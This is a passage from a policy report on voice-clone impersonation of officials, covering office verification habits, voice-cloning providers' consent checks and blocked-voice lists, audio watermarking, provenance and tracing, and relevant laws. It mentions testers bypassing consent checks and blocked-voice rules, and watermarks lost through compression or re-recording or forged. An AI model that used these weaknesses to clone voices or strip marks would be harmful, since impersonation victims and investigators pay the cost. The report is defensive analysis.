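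Staff also have to keep to the channels they have promised to use. In December 2025 the NCSC advised British members of parliament not to use informal messaging apps for parliamentary work, The Independent reported. If an office follows that advice, any WhatsApp message about parliamentary business is suspicious in itself. Staff lose that warning sign if the minister ignores the advice every week, because such messages then look normal.

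It is unclear how much public warnings help. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about government and police impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, although it had published an earlier version of its warning in 2022. If the category is the same as in its annual report, complaints rose from about 2,700 a month in 2025 to about 4,100 a month in 2026. The warnings may still have helped, because more scams might have succeeded without them. Warnings may also lead more victims to complain.

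### Delay, rank, privacy and access

These checks take time, and staff who have to check everything are likely to stop checking at all. It makes sense to skip the checks for routine matters such as lunch plans, but always check requests for money, codes, sensitive documents, account access or introductions. Staff should check these requests even when nothing seems wrong, because a good impostor won't raise suspicion.

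Staff may find it harder to question a superior than to accept the delay a check causes. The Ferrari executive apologised before questioning someone he already suspected of being an impostor, and a junior aide would find it harder still to question a minister. The minister can help by ordering staff to check and thanking them when they do, even when the call interrupts dinner, because one angry reaction could undo a lot of training.

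Verification can also give attackers more private information to steal. A directory of relatives' and donors' personal numbers is useful for callbacks, but it would be just as useful to an impostor as the contacts Wiles believed someone had stolen, so the office should limit who can see it. Disappearing messages reduce what an attacker can read after taking over an account, and the NCSC, FBI and CISA all recommend them, but officials may have a legal duty to keep some messages.

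Some checks exclude people with disabilities. Oommen and Sharma interviewed 16 blind and partially sighted people about proving their identity to American government services. When people couldn't use a check on their own, they often turned to less secure alternatives. Some had to read their social security numbers aloud in a public office because they couldn't see the screen. The study was about public benefits, but an aide who can't read a safety number on a screen could face a similar problem.

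Several interviewees relied mainly on the telephone, which voice cloning makes less trustworthy. A callback or secret word would suit them better than comparing codes on a screen. A deaf relative might need to confirm a request by text, using a second account both people set up in advance. Offices should offer such alternatives to everyone, but they must be equally secure, or an impostor will claim to need the weakest one.

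## Consent checks and refusals by voice-model providers

Voice-model providers are organisations that offer voice cloning or release models that can do it. They can refuse to copy a voice without its owner's consent, which lets them act before there is a fake voice note for an office to check. Several have tightened their rules since 2023, sometimes soon after a scandal or a complaint.

### From 4chan to a list of forbidden voices

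In early 2023, members of the web forum 4chan used a test version of ElevenLabs' cloning software to make fake clips of famous people saying offensive things. One clip sounded like the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the user who made it. It was considering asking for payment details or full identification before cloning a voice, or checking every request by hand.

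A year later, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. An unnamed source quoted in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) said that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the person who made the audio. The audio was traced to the account only after voters had received the calls.

ElevenLabs' website had allowed some clones of public figures. After the robocall, the company introduced a "no-go voices" policy that forbade cloning politicians who were running for office. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes how reporters then tested the policy and were still able to clone Biden's voice.

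OpenAI was more cautious and released its Voice Engine model in stages. The model, developed in late 2022, could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that it first used the model publicly in September 2023, for ChatGPT's spoken replies, and only with preset voices. Late that year, it began letting a small group of partners clone voices.

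In March 2024, OpenAI announced that it would not release its synthetic-voice model widely yet. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said that partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also argued that any broad release should include a check that the speaker was knowingly taking part and a list of prominent people whose voices would be blocked.

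More than two years later, OpenAI still offers voice cloning from a recording only to eligible customers, and limits each organisation to 20 voices. Its current developer guide describes the consent check in detail but doesn't mention a list of blocked voices, though OpenAI could be using one without disclosing it.

### Six products tested by Consumer Reports

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a comparison of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, as an impostor might do with a speech or podcast. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or similar declaration that the researchers had the right to clone the voice.

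Resemble AI required a real-time recording, but the researchers got past this easily, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a particular consent statement, which NBC Miami called "somewhat effective". Consumer Reports concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that the four companies relying on declarations had failed to take basic steps, and that products with minimal safeguards might break existing consumer protection law.

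Testing the products is more useful than reading their terms of service because it shows what they allowed, and all of these companies could truthfully say they required consent. The test didn't measure how often people cloned voices without permission, or how many of those clones reached a victim.

Consumer Reports later sent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, a request from more than 75,000 people to investigate the industry. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, Consumer Reports policy analyst Grace Gedye cited the impersonation of Marco Rubio as a reason to act. But nobody has publicly identified the software used for the Rubio voicemails, so it is unclear whether a stricter provider could have prevented them.

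### What providers ask for now

| Provider and product | Who can use it | Evidence of consent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | Customers | A declaration, and possibly a spoken check |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Customers on certain paid plans | A text read aloud and compared with the samples |
| OpenAI, voice from a recording | Eligible customers | A fixed phrase in the same voice as the sample |
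| OpenAI, voice from a written description | All customers of its developer service | None, since there is no recording to copy |
| Google, Instant Custom Voice | Customers who request access | A fixed phrase and a separate sample |
| Microsoft, personal voice | Registered customers whom Microsoft finds eligible | A statement naming the speaker and the company |
| Resemble AI, as tested in 2025 | Account holders | A recording made in real time |
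| Speechify, service for developers | Paying customers | A new phrase each time, in the same voice as the sample |

ElevenLabs' site is inconsistent about whether instant clones require a spoken check. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, both instant and professional clones do. But Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, a guide on ElevenLabs' site, lists only "consent confirmation" for instant clones, and ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* requires users to confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice. The spoken check may be new, but an instant clone probably still needs only a declaration, as it did when Consumer Reports tested it. This matters because an instant clone needs only about a minute of audio, while a professional one needs at least half an hour.

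The rule for professional clones is much stricter. Customers can clone only their own voice, even with another person's permission, according to ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*. To let a colleague use their voice, a person has to make the clone on their own account and share it.

Google restricts access to its voice-cloning feature, according to Google Cloud's *Voice cloning*. Customers record a fixed sentence of consent and a voice sample of up to ten seconds. Google tells them to make both recordings in the same surroundings, according to *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*, the Chinese edition of the guide. Runway, a video software company, also has customers read a short script before it trains a custom voice, according to its *Voice verification*.

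Microsoft asks speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use their voice, so they consent to use by a particular company. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Custom Neural Voice in limited access*, Microsoft also compared the consent recording with the training audio and reviewed each proposed use when it launched an earlier cloning product.

For a time, Microsoft also had the strictest rule on politics. Its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* banned customers from simulating the voices of politicians or government officials "even with their consent". This goes further than preventing fraud, but there is a case for it, because people who regularly receive synthetic messages in a minister's voice from the minister's own office will have less reason to suspect a fake. Microsoft has since replaced that code with a single one for all its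 AI services, so the old wording may not reflect its current policy.

Speechify changed its policy most abruptly. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group working with law students, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate the company. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify asked users to read a script but didn't check what they read, and it didn't block politicians' voices or fraudulent text. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall.

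Two months later, on September 23, Speechify stopped accepting a typed name and email address as proof of consent in its service for developers. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* said the company had given less than its usual twelve months' notice because cloning without checking the speaker's agreement was "a safety liability". It didn't mention the complaint, whose cloning tests used Speechify Studio, a separate product for creators. The change for developers therefore doesn't show that the company fixed the problems the testers found.

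Some newer services seem to ask for less. According to xAI's developer guide, *Custom Voices*, a cloning request has to include only an audio file. The guide describes no consent recording, though xAI may ask for consent elsewhere. The feature is available throughout the United States except in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. The threat of lawsuits under that law may be the reason for the exception.

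### What a check can prove

A ticked box declaring that the speaker consented does not prove that they did. The declaration may make an honest user think twice, and it gives the provider grounds to close an account, but an impostor can easily lie.

A spoken phrase matched to the sample is much better evidence. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes a version with these steps:

1. The customer enters the speaker's full name and receives a phrase that works only once.
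2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording and checks the words against the phrase.
4. Speechify compares the speaker's voice with the sample the customer wants to clone.
5. If both match, Speechify creates the voice and keeps the recording as a record of consent.

When a provider has the speaker read a new phrase that expires quickly, an old recording of the speaker won't contain the right words. A fixed sentence like OpenAI's or Google's lacks this advantage, which is a good reason to prefer unique consent statements. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports recommended them.

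Even with a unique phrase, a match shows only that someone who sounds like the person in the sample agreed. The customer supplies the name, so the match doesn't establish who that person is, and the speaker may have agreed without knowing what the clone is for. The check also relies on voice-comparison software, which scores some clones higher than real recordings, so it can't completely rule out synthetic speech.

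Identity checks verify who the customer is, but someone with a valid passport can still clone their boss's voice without permission. Knowing the customer's identity mainly helps investigators afterwards, though it may also deter people who expect an investigation. A provider can also check consent without verifying identity. Descript had one of the better consent checks in the 2025 comparison but required only a name and email address to open an account, as Claburn reported for The Register.

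A provider with a blocked-voice list compares each new voice with recordings of the people listed and refuses close matches. A match shows only that two voices are similar, and the lack of a match means little if the person isn't on the list. Text screening ignores the voice and checks the requested words for signs of fraud. It might stop a demand for bail money, but the only known request from the Rubio impersonator was an invitation to talk on Signal, which contains nothing for a filter to flag.

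These checks don't help when the target doesn't know the voice of the person being impersonated, as was probably the case with the false secretaries in Singapore and Mexico. A human accomplice or a generic synthetic voice is then good enough. OpenAI lets any developer create a voice from a written description and forbids requests to imitate a named person, but a caller could still request a polite, middle-aged voice and use it to pose as the minister's secretary.

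### Should aides and spouses be on a list?

Lists of blocked voices mostly protect famous people. ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions blocks on "celebrity and other high risk voices", and OpenAI's proposed list was for prominent figures. A senator's husband or a minister's scheduler is unlikely to count as prominent, but a clone of the scheduler's voice could be very useful against the minister, who hears that voice every day and trusts it.

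Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, make a similar point about less famous people in general, arguing that attackers have reason to choose valuable targets with weak legal and platform protection. They built a classification of voice-cloning risks from 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the United States and more than 2,000 online discussions. Aides and spouses fit the description of such targets well, but the argument is about incentives and does not measure how often attackers choose them.

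One solution would be a register of people close to officials, with every provider refusing to clone the voice of anyone listed. If each of the 535 members of the US Congress listed twenty people, the register would contain 10,700 names, before counting people close to ministers, governors or foreign governments. It would need updating as staff leave and friendships end, and a politician may not want to give a private company a list of the donors they talk to.

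A long list would also block more innocent people. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, which is an invented and generous figure. If the list contains *L* voices and the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly blocks a new customer is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*L*.

A register of 100 famous voices would wrongly block 0.01% of new customers, and a register of 10,000 aides and relatives would wrongly block about 1%. Opening the register to everyone would mean that being on it revealed nothing, but it would also make the register nearly useless, because with a million voices it would wrongly block 63% of new customers.

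The worst problem is the information the register would reveal. It would show who is close to whom in government, which attackers now have to work out from stolen inboxes and social media. It would also need a sample or numerical description of each voice. A system like Zyphra's generates speech from such a description, so a stolen description could be as useful to an impostor as a stolen recording. Even without a theft, a distinctive refusal message could confirm that somebody was on the register.

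A universal consent check avoids most of this. It covers everyone's voice, so it protects the scheduler without the provider having to learn whom she works for. It also protects people whom no office would think to register, such as an old school friend. The check takes every honest customer a minute, but a government wouldn't have to collect the names and voices of its most exposed people in one place.

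### Why a 99% accurate filter is mostly wrong

Text screening looks attractive because it could catch a harmful message in anyone's voice. But abuse is probably rare compared with audiobooks, adverts and video narration, and rarity makes even a good filter unreliable. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is abusive, and that a filter catches 99% of abuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. Out of ten million requests:

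| | Abusive | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 flags are correct, so if the provider refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 1,000 legitimate requests for each abusive one it stops.

The provider could instead have people review the flags. At two minutes each, the reviews would take more than 3,300 hours, or about 34 hours per abusive request. That might still be worthwhile if reviewers can recognise the abusive requests, since a single fraud can cost a million euros. Many would be hard to recognise, because an impostor who wants an introduction or a briefing paper asks for it in ordinary language.

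The provider can raise the share of flagged requests that are abusive by screening fewer requests, for instance only those in newly cloned voices that mention money, codes or an official's name. If one in 1,000 of these is abusive, about one in eleven of the requests the same filter flags will be abusive. But the filter will miss any abuse outside that group.

Consent checks also make mistakes, but these are easier to fix than a content filter's. A speaker who misreads the consent phrase can read it again, whereas an author whose thriller is blocked because it contains a ransom demand can't easily prove that it is fiction.

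### Satire, dubbing and people who can't read the phrase

Providers have good reason to be strict about consent. A false message can do damage within minutes, and closing the account later can't undo it. Most people who want to clone a voice for a legitimate purpose can ask its owner, and anyone who wants to clone the voice of a minister's aide without her knowledge is unlikely to have a legitimate purpose.

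Satire is the clearest exception, because politicians rarely consent to being mocked, and requiring their consent lets them veto one form of criticism. A provider that judges how customers use a voice could allow obvious parody and punish fraud. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, says that the company considers the purpose and circumstances of possible violations and allows appeals.

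A provider usually can't tell who will hear a clip, and the same sentence can be a joke in a comedy show and a lie in a voice note. Restrictions on voice cloning conflict with satire only in limited cases, because satire works only when the audience recognises the voice. Comedians have little use for a clone of a scheduler's voice, so a strict rule on cloning people who aren't public figures would barely affect satirists. For famous politicians, a provider could review applications from comedy programmes or leave the satire to human impressionists.

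Consent checks are easier to apply to dubbing, since the speaker usually wants the translation and can read a consent phrase aloud. HeyGen, one of OpenAI's early partners, used Voice Engine to translate videos in the speaker's own voice. Microsoft has approved dubbing for films and other entertainment if the customer keeps sole control of the voice. A universal consent check would mainly affect the dubbing of archive footage of people who are dead or can't be found.

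Assistive speech is the best argument against a consent rule without exceptions. OpenAI describes a young patient who lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Doctors restored her voice with Voice Engine, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Someone in her position might be unable to read a consent phrase, and under Speechify's rules nobody else can give permission for her. People can sometimes record their voices in advance, but not if they lose them to a sudden illness.

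That patient had doctors who knew her and could confirm what she wanted. A provider could accept similar confirmation from a hospital or speech therapist and have its own staff review each request, since there should be few enough for them to handle. An impostor might claim to be ill to get this exception, but the provider could expose many false claims by calling the hospital on a number it had found itself.

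Text filters can also harm people who rely on synthetic speech. If someone speaks 300 sentences a day through a device, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would interrupt the person about three times a day. A company would also be inspecting everything the person said.

### When anyone can download the model

All these rules work only if the impostor needs a company's permission. People can download an open-weight model like Zyphra's and run it themselves, with no consent check and no account that a company could close. If determined impostors all switch to such models, stricter checks will burden honest customers while stopping hardly anyone.

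This argument is strong for intelligence services and professional fraudsters. The Singapore gang prepared forged documents and several fake dignitaries, so having to install a program would probably not have deterred them. The argument is weaker for people acting on impulse. The 4chan users and the maker of the Biden robocall chose a commercial service, presumably because it was convenient.

The effect of refusals depends on how many of the people refused succeed with another tool. Suppose that a share *h* of would-be impostors start with a commercial service, the service's checks stop a share *c* of them, and a share *s* of those stopped switch to another tool and succeed. The checks then reduce impersonation by *h* × *c* × (1 − *s*). With made-up values of *h* = 60%, *c* = 80% and *s* = 50%, the reduction is 24%. If *s* is 90%, the reduction falls to about 5%.

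Nobody seems to have measured *s*. Speechify's change could provide some evidence, because it ended the old form of consent for all developers on September 23. Researchers could compare reports of abusive clips from Speechify's service before and after that date, and check whether reports about other services rose.

Developers of open models have fewer options. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", which allows cloning only after the speaker has explicitly agreed. The gate suits a public demonstration on a website, but someone who downloads the whole system can remove it, so it mainly helps developers who want to behave responsibly.

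A developer could also publish a model with a set of ready-made voices and withhold the part that clones a voice from a new recording. People could still use the model for audiobooks and many assistive devices, but not to recreate a voice they had lost. Others might eventually rebuild the missing part, though that would take more skill than downloading a file. The developer has to decide this before release, because it can't withdraw a downloaded model the way it can close an account.

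### Which refusal rules the evidence supports

The consent check with the best evidence requires the speaker to say a new phrase, which the provider matches to the voice sample before any cloning, including instant cloning. Consumer Reports showed that people could clone a voice by declaring that they had consent, without proving it, and that requiring a spoken statement worked better. Speechify has adopted single-use phrases, which suggests that the rule is commercially practical. But Consumer Reports tested products, and no study shows that any provider's rule has reduced the impersonation of officials or the people around them.

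A short list of blocked voices is reasonable as extra protection for heads of government and other well-known officials, whose speeches give impostors plenty of audio. ElevenLabs' block failed in 2024, which is a reason not to rely on a list alone. There is no good case for adding aides, relatives and donors to the list, since a consent check can protect them without identifying them.

Text filters are better for flagging requests for review than for refusing them automatically, at least until providers publish error rates that justify automatic refusal. Identity checks are worth requiring where one customer can create many voices, because an investigator will need to know who that customer is. They are harder to justify for someone cloning only their own voice, who may have no suitable identity document or a good reason to stay anonymous.

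Providers that adopt a spoken check should apply it to the clones they already host. Speechify did not apply its check to existing voices, so anyone who cloned an aide's voice without her consent before September 23 may still be able to use the clone.

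## Labels, watermarks and tracing of synthetic speech

Refusals by providers won't stop every cloned voice, and disclosure is supposed to limit the harm from those that get through. The word covers four different things:

- A caller or service tells the listener during the call that the voice is synthetic.
- A provider marks the audio so that software can recognise it later.
- A provider keeps records that help investigators trace a clip to an account.
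- A provider or public body notifies the person whose voice someone copied.

An announcement during the call that the voice is synthetic would be the most useful to an aide, but nobody impersonating a chief of staff will make one. Announcements by honest callers don't help much either, because people are bad at recognizing synthetic voices and would rarely notice that an announcement was missing.

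### How a watermark gets into speech

An audio watermark is a change to the sound that people can't hear but matching software can find. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe it with two functions. The embedding function *E* takes the original audio *x* and a message *w*, which is a string of bits, and produces the marked audio:

*x*_w = *E*(*x*, *w*)

The extraction function takes a clip that may have been altered since it was watermarked and returns its best estimate of the message. Random guessing would get about half the bits right, so software reports a match only when well over 50% of the bits agree with the expected message. Some watermarks carry no message, and their detectors only report whether a mark is present.

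Newer watermarking systems train two neural networks together. One adds the mark to a clip, and the other tries to detect it after the training software has distorted the clip, for example by compressing it. AudioSeal, a system from Meta, can also locate a mark within a recording, which could reveal a synthetic sentence in otherwise genuine speech.

Watermarking speech costs little and barely affects how it sounds. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) estimates that watermarking with AudioSeal costs about $5 per 1,000 hours of audio. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026), 26 listeners compared watermarked clips with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the AudioSeal clips 0.14 lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

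### Signed records travel beside the sound

Provenance metadata is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file instead of hidden in the sound. Under C2PA, a widely used standard, a cryptographic signature ties the record to the file's exact contents. Software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The record can hold much more information than a watermark, and nobody can forge the signature without the signer's key.

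Signed metadata is easy to lose. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that re-encoding a file, or uploading it to a platform that processes it, can strip or invalidate the metadata. A messaging app that recompresses audio can have much the same effect. Re-recording creates a new file without the metadata, and a phone call transmits only sound, so the metadata never reaches the listener. Signed metadata is therefore more useful for a campaign advert that people download intact than for a voice note.

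C2PA offers two ways to recover a lost record. Software can read a watermark that points to the record in a database, or calculate a fingerprint from the clip and search for a match. Both work only if someone has registered the clip, which an impostor running a downloaded model has no reason to do.

### What survives a phone call or a messaging app

Juvela measured how often detectors found a watermark after different kinds of processing. Each detector was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked clips. WavMark is a Microsoft system, and Juvela trained the third system to survive compression by neural networks.

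| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Opus compression, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| MP3 compression, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Reverberation | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| Neural compression, seven settings | 1% to 100% | 0% to 99% | 63% to 98% |

Many calling and messaging apps use Opus, so the second row is encouraging for voice notes. However, Juvela compressed the clips with software instead of sending them through a real app, which might compress them more heavily.

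Neural compression, which rebuilds speech from a very small amount of data, can remove a watermark. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) describes neural compression and noise removal as routine steps in storing and transmitting audio. A mark can therefore disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Juvela's system held up much better than AudioSeal against most of the neural compression, but worse against ordinary compression and reverberation.

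Traditional phone lines cause a different problem because they carry only frequencies up to about 4 kHz. Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated such a line and found that the standard version of AudioSeal kept 99.9% of its message bits. The version for streaming audio kept 50.5%, no better than guessing, because most of its watermark lies between 4 and 6 kHz. A provider could easily choose the streaming version for live calls without realising that the watermark won't survive a traditional phone line.

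Playing a clip aloud and recording it again damages watermarks more. Wen and colleagues tested nine systems this way, and only two still gave reliable readings at half a metre. At 2.5 and 5 metres, most systems read fewer than 60% of the bits correctly. With only five clips per system, the figures are rough, but the drop is large. An aide who plays a suspicious voice note aloud and records it on another phone could lose the best lead to its origin. It is safer to keep the original message and let security staff export the file.

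Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking systems, and none withstood every kind of distortion they tried. A provider that discovers a weakness can improve the watermark in future clips, but not in clips already in circulation.

### Why a missing watermark never proves that speech is real

Finding no watermark may mean that a real person spoke. It may also mean that the speech-generation tool added no mark, that the mark was lost in transmission, or that the recipient used the wrong detector.

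Suppose that a share *m* of fake voice notes start with a mark the recipient's detector can read, and that a share *s* of those marks survive the journey. The chance that a fake arrives without a readable mark is then

1 − *ms*.

Suppose an aide thinks a note is equally likely to be real or fake, and real speech never triggers the detector. With made-up values of 60% for *m* and 90% for *s*, 46% of fakes arrive without a readable mark. Finding no mark lowers the chance that the note is fake from 50% to about 32%. If criminals mostly choose tools that add no mark, so that *m* is 10%, the chance falls only to about 48%. In both cases, the aide still needs to call the minister before sending a confidential paper.

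Finding a mark is more informative than finding none, but it doesn't prove fraud, because the minister's office may have dubbed a speech with a synthetic voice, or the sender may use a speech-generating device.

Automated detectors could help with unmarked clips because they look for traces of synthesis instead of a deliberate mark. But developers train them on examples of fake speech, and many of those examples now carry watermarks. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, found that a detector can learn to look for the watermark instead. They trained two detectors that differed only in whether the fake training clips carried a mark:

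| | Trained on marked fakes | Trained on unmarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked fakes missed | 80% | 37% |
| Marked genuine recordings labelled fake | 58% | 0.3% |

They also tested a commercial detector on 100 genuine recordings. Adding a watermark raised its false alarms from 4% to 13%, although the detector caught nearly all the fakes with or without a watermark. Müller also works for Resemble AI, whose own watermark caused the most false alarms, so the result does not favour his employer. Training on watermarked examples of both real and fake speech largely fixed the problem.

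Someone could add a synthetic-speech watermark to a genuine but politically embarrassing recording, then cite a detector's result to claim it is fake. An office shouldn't treat detector results as proof that a recording is genuine or fake.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark genuine speech instead of synthetic speech. During a call, the speaker's phone emits sound too high to hear and records its reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. The phone combines these reflections with the speech to make a watermark, and the receiving phone checks that the voice and movements match. The process adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay.

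If two people always use this system, a missing mark is a useful warning. But like CallShield, it requires compatible software on both phones and works only in live calls. The recordings collected came from just 22 speakers. A human mimic might also pass, because the mimic's mouth really would be producing the words.

### How investigators traced the Biden robocall

Tracing appears to have worked on a robocall that imitated Joe Biden in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, although the call targeted voters and not a decision-maker. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, analysed a recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made it. ElevenLabs then reportedly suspended the account involved.

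New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), citing NBC News, reported that the political consultant Steve Kramer had allegedly hired Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana, to make the voice clone used in the calls. Kramer was working for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Phillips denied knowing about the scheme. Kramer admitted arranging the call and said he had meant it as a warning about the technology.

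The calls could also be traced through the phone system. According to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024), Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used Life Corp. to route the calls through Lingo Telecom. Lingo gave the calls the highest caller-ID rating, although the number they displayed was false. The number belonged to a New Hampshire political operative who had no part in the scheme, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Kramer admitted choosing the number and writing the script.

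The US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2024), proposed fining Kramer $6 million in May 2024 and imposed the fine in September. Lingo settled for $1 million. The FCC fined Kramer for using a false number rather than a false voice, and Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the regulator accused neither him nor Lingo of breaking the law on robocalls. New Hampshire prosecutors also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

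The audio analysis helped identify the tool, but the case against Kramer rested largely on his admissions and the people and companies he had hired. A private voice note leaves much less to trace. Whoever impersonated Marco Rubio on Signal needed no call-routing company and may not have hired anyone. In a case like that, a watermark traceable to an account with the provider could be one of the few leads, which is the best argument for marking synthetic speech by default.

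### When tracing names the wrong person

A watermark can also lead investigators to the wrong account. AudioSeal's message has only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. A provider that made ten million clips would have to use each value about 150 times, so even a message read without error would match about 150 clips.

Watermarks are also sometimes misread. Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered all 16 bits from 97.8% of clips after MP3 compression. AudioSeal has no error correction, so a misread message can look like someone else's valid message. A longer message with error correction would reduce both problems. It would not rule out a stolen account or a forged watermark. Müller and Debus cite attacks that almost always succeeded in replacing genuine watermarks with forged ones.

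When a clip has no watermark, investigators may try to work out whose voice it copies. Software compares the clip with a collection of known voices and names the closest one if the similarity passes a threshold. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested this on recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, with about 1,100 in the collection and 65 freelancers left out.

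| What the software compared with the known voices | General English model | Model trained on Japanese voice actors |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a known actor, similar enough to that actor to pass | 68% | 82% |
| Clone of a known actor, wrongly attributed to another | 19% | 1.5% |
| Clone of a freelancer, attributed to a known actor | 54% | 14% |
| Real recording of a freelancer, attributed to a known actor | 49% | 17.5% |
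| Voice invented from a written description, attributed to a known actor | 17% | 12% |

The clones in the first three rows come from one cloning system. With the English model, more than half of its clones of freelancers pointed to an innocent actor. Real recordings of the same freelancers did so almost as often, so the main problem was that many of the actors had similar voices, rather than anything strange about the clones.

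Raising the threshold could cut the English model's wrongful attributions of known actors' clones from 19% to 0.3%, but the model would then recognise only 14% of those clones instead of 68%. The English model also misidentified 24.5% of women's genuine recordings, compared with 6.3% of men's, a gap that the specialised model didn't have.

Voice actors are an unusually hard test because they perform in many styles. Using the best of the standard scoring methods, Kato found error rates for the actors about two to six times those for members of the Japanese public. Fewer than one in two comparisons involving civil servants would therefore probably implicate an innocent person. But a false match becomes more likely as the number of known voices grows. With 100 actors to choose from, the English model misidentified 7% of genuine recordings, and with about 1,100 it misidentified roughly twice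 as many.

If an impostor uses an invented voice to pose as a minister's secretary, and investigators use software to compare the call with recordings of everyone in the ministry, the closest match could be a junior official who had nothing to do with it. Kato recommends that such software be able to give no answer, and that people review its matches before anyone acts on them. Even then, a match should be only one piece of evidence, because people also make mistakes with similar voices.

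### Would the law reach a private voice note?

In February 2024, after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the American law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent first. According to Nextgov, the ruling also gave state attorneys general more authority to pursue people who use cloned voices in robocall scams. But in June 2025, the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of that law. The FCC's ruling is about phone calls, so it probably doesn't cover a voice note sent through Signal or WhatsApp.

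The European Union's AI Act is more likely to affect the note, because it regulates the AI provider as well as the sender. Providers must mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Both duties began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Net Influencer reported that the disclosure duty had no grace period.

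If a criminal uses a service that complies, the note may arrive with a mark. But the criminal will ignore the duty to disclose, and the Act exempts personal, non-professional use anyway. The Act also doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so a provider could add a mark that often disappears and argue that nothing better was technically feasible.

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, is similar but covers only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed hidden information in audio, including the provider's name and the time of creation, and offer a free tool that reads it. This could help someone who receives a voice clone made with a large commercial service, but not one made with a small service or a downloaded model.

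Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, explains that India's 2026 amendments to its IT Rules strengthened requirements for labelling and traceability. Since February 20, services that create synthetic audio have had to begin it with a spoken notice and, where technically feasible, embed lasting information about its origin. Of these measures, only the spoken notice could alert an aide without software. It works only if the criminal uses a complying service and the notice is still in the recording when it reaches the aide.

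None of the four therefore reliably reaches a criminal's private voice note.

### What providers should have to do

Watermarks should be on by default, including for paying customers. They are cheap, and even a mark that only sometimes survives gives investigators leads they wouldn't otherwise have. Providers should publish tests of how well their watermarks survive phone lines, popular messaging apps and re-recording, because a test on clean files does little to show whether a mark will survive in a voice note.

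Public detectors are useful only if people know which one to use. Suppose 50 providers each offer a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips. If the errors are independent, an aide who tries all 50 on a real voice note has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, providers can avoid this problem by embedding a readable "signpost" to the right detector or running a shared one, according to the law firm Freshfields.

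An aide also shouldn't have to give a company a confidential recording to find out whether it is synthetic. Detectors that run on the user's own device would avoid this, but would also let impostors test clips in private. California's law strikes a sensible compromise by requiring detection tools to identify the system that made a clip without disclosing personal information about the person who used it.

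Tracing a clip to a person requires the provider to keep records, and those records create the biggest conflict with privacy. A complete log would help investigators, but for someone who relies on a speech device it would be a transcript of their daily life. It would also expose journalists' sources and satirists to anyone who stole or demanded the data.

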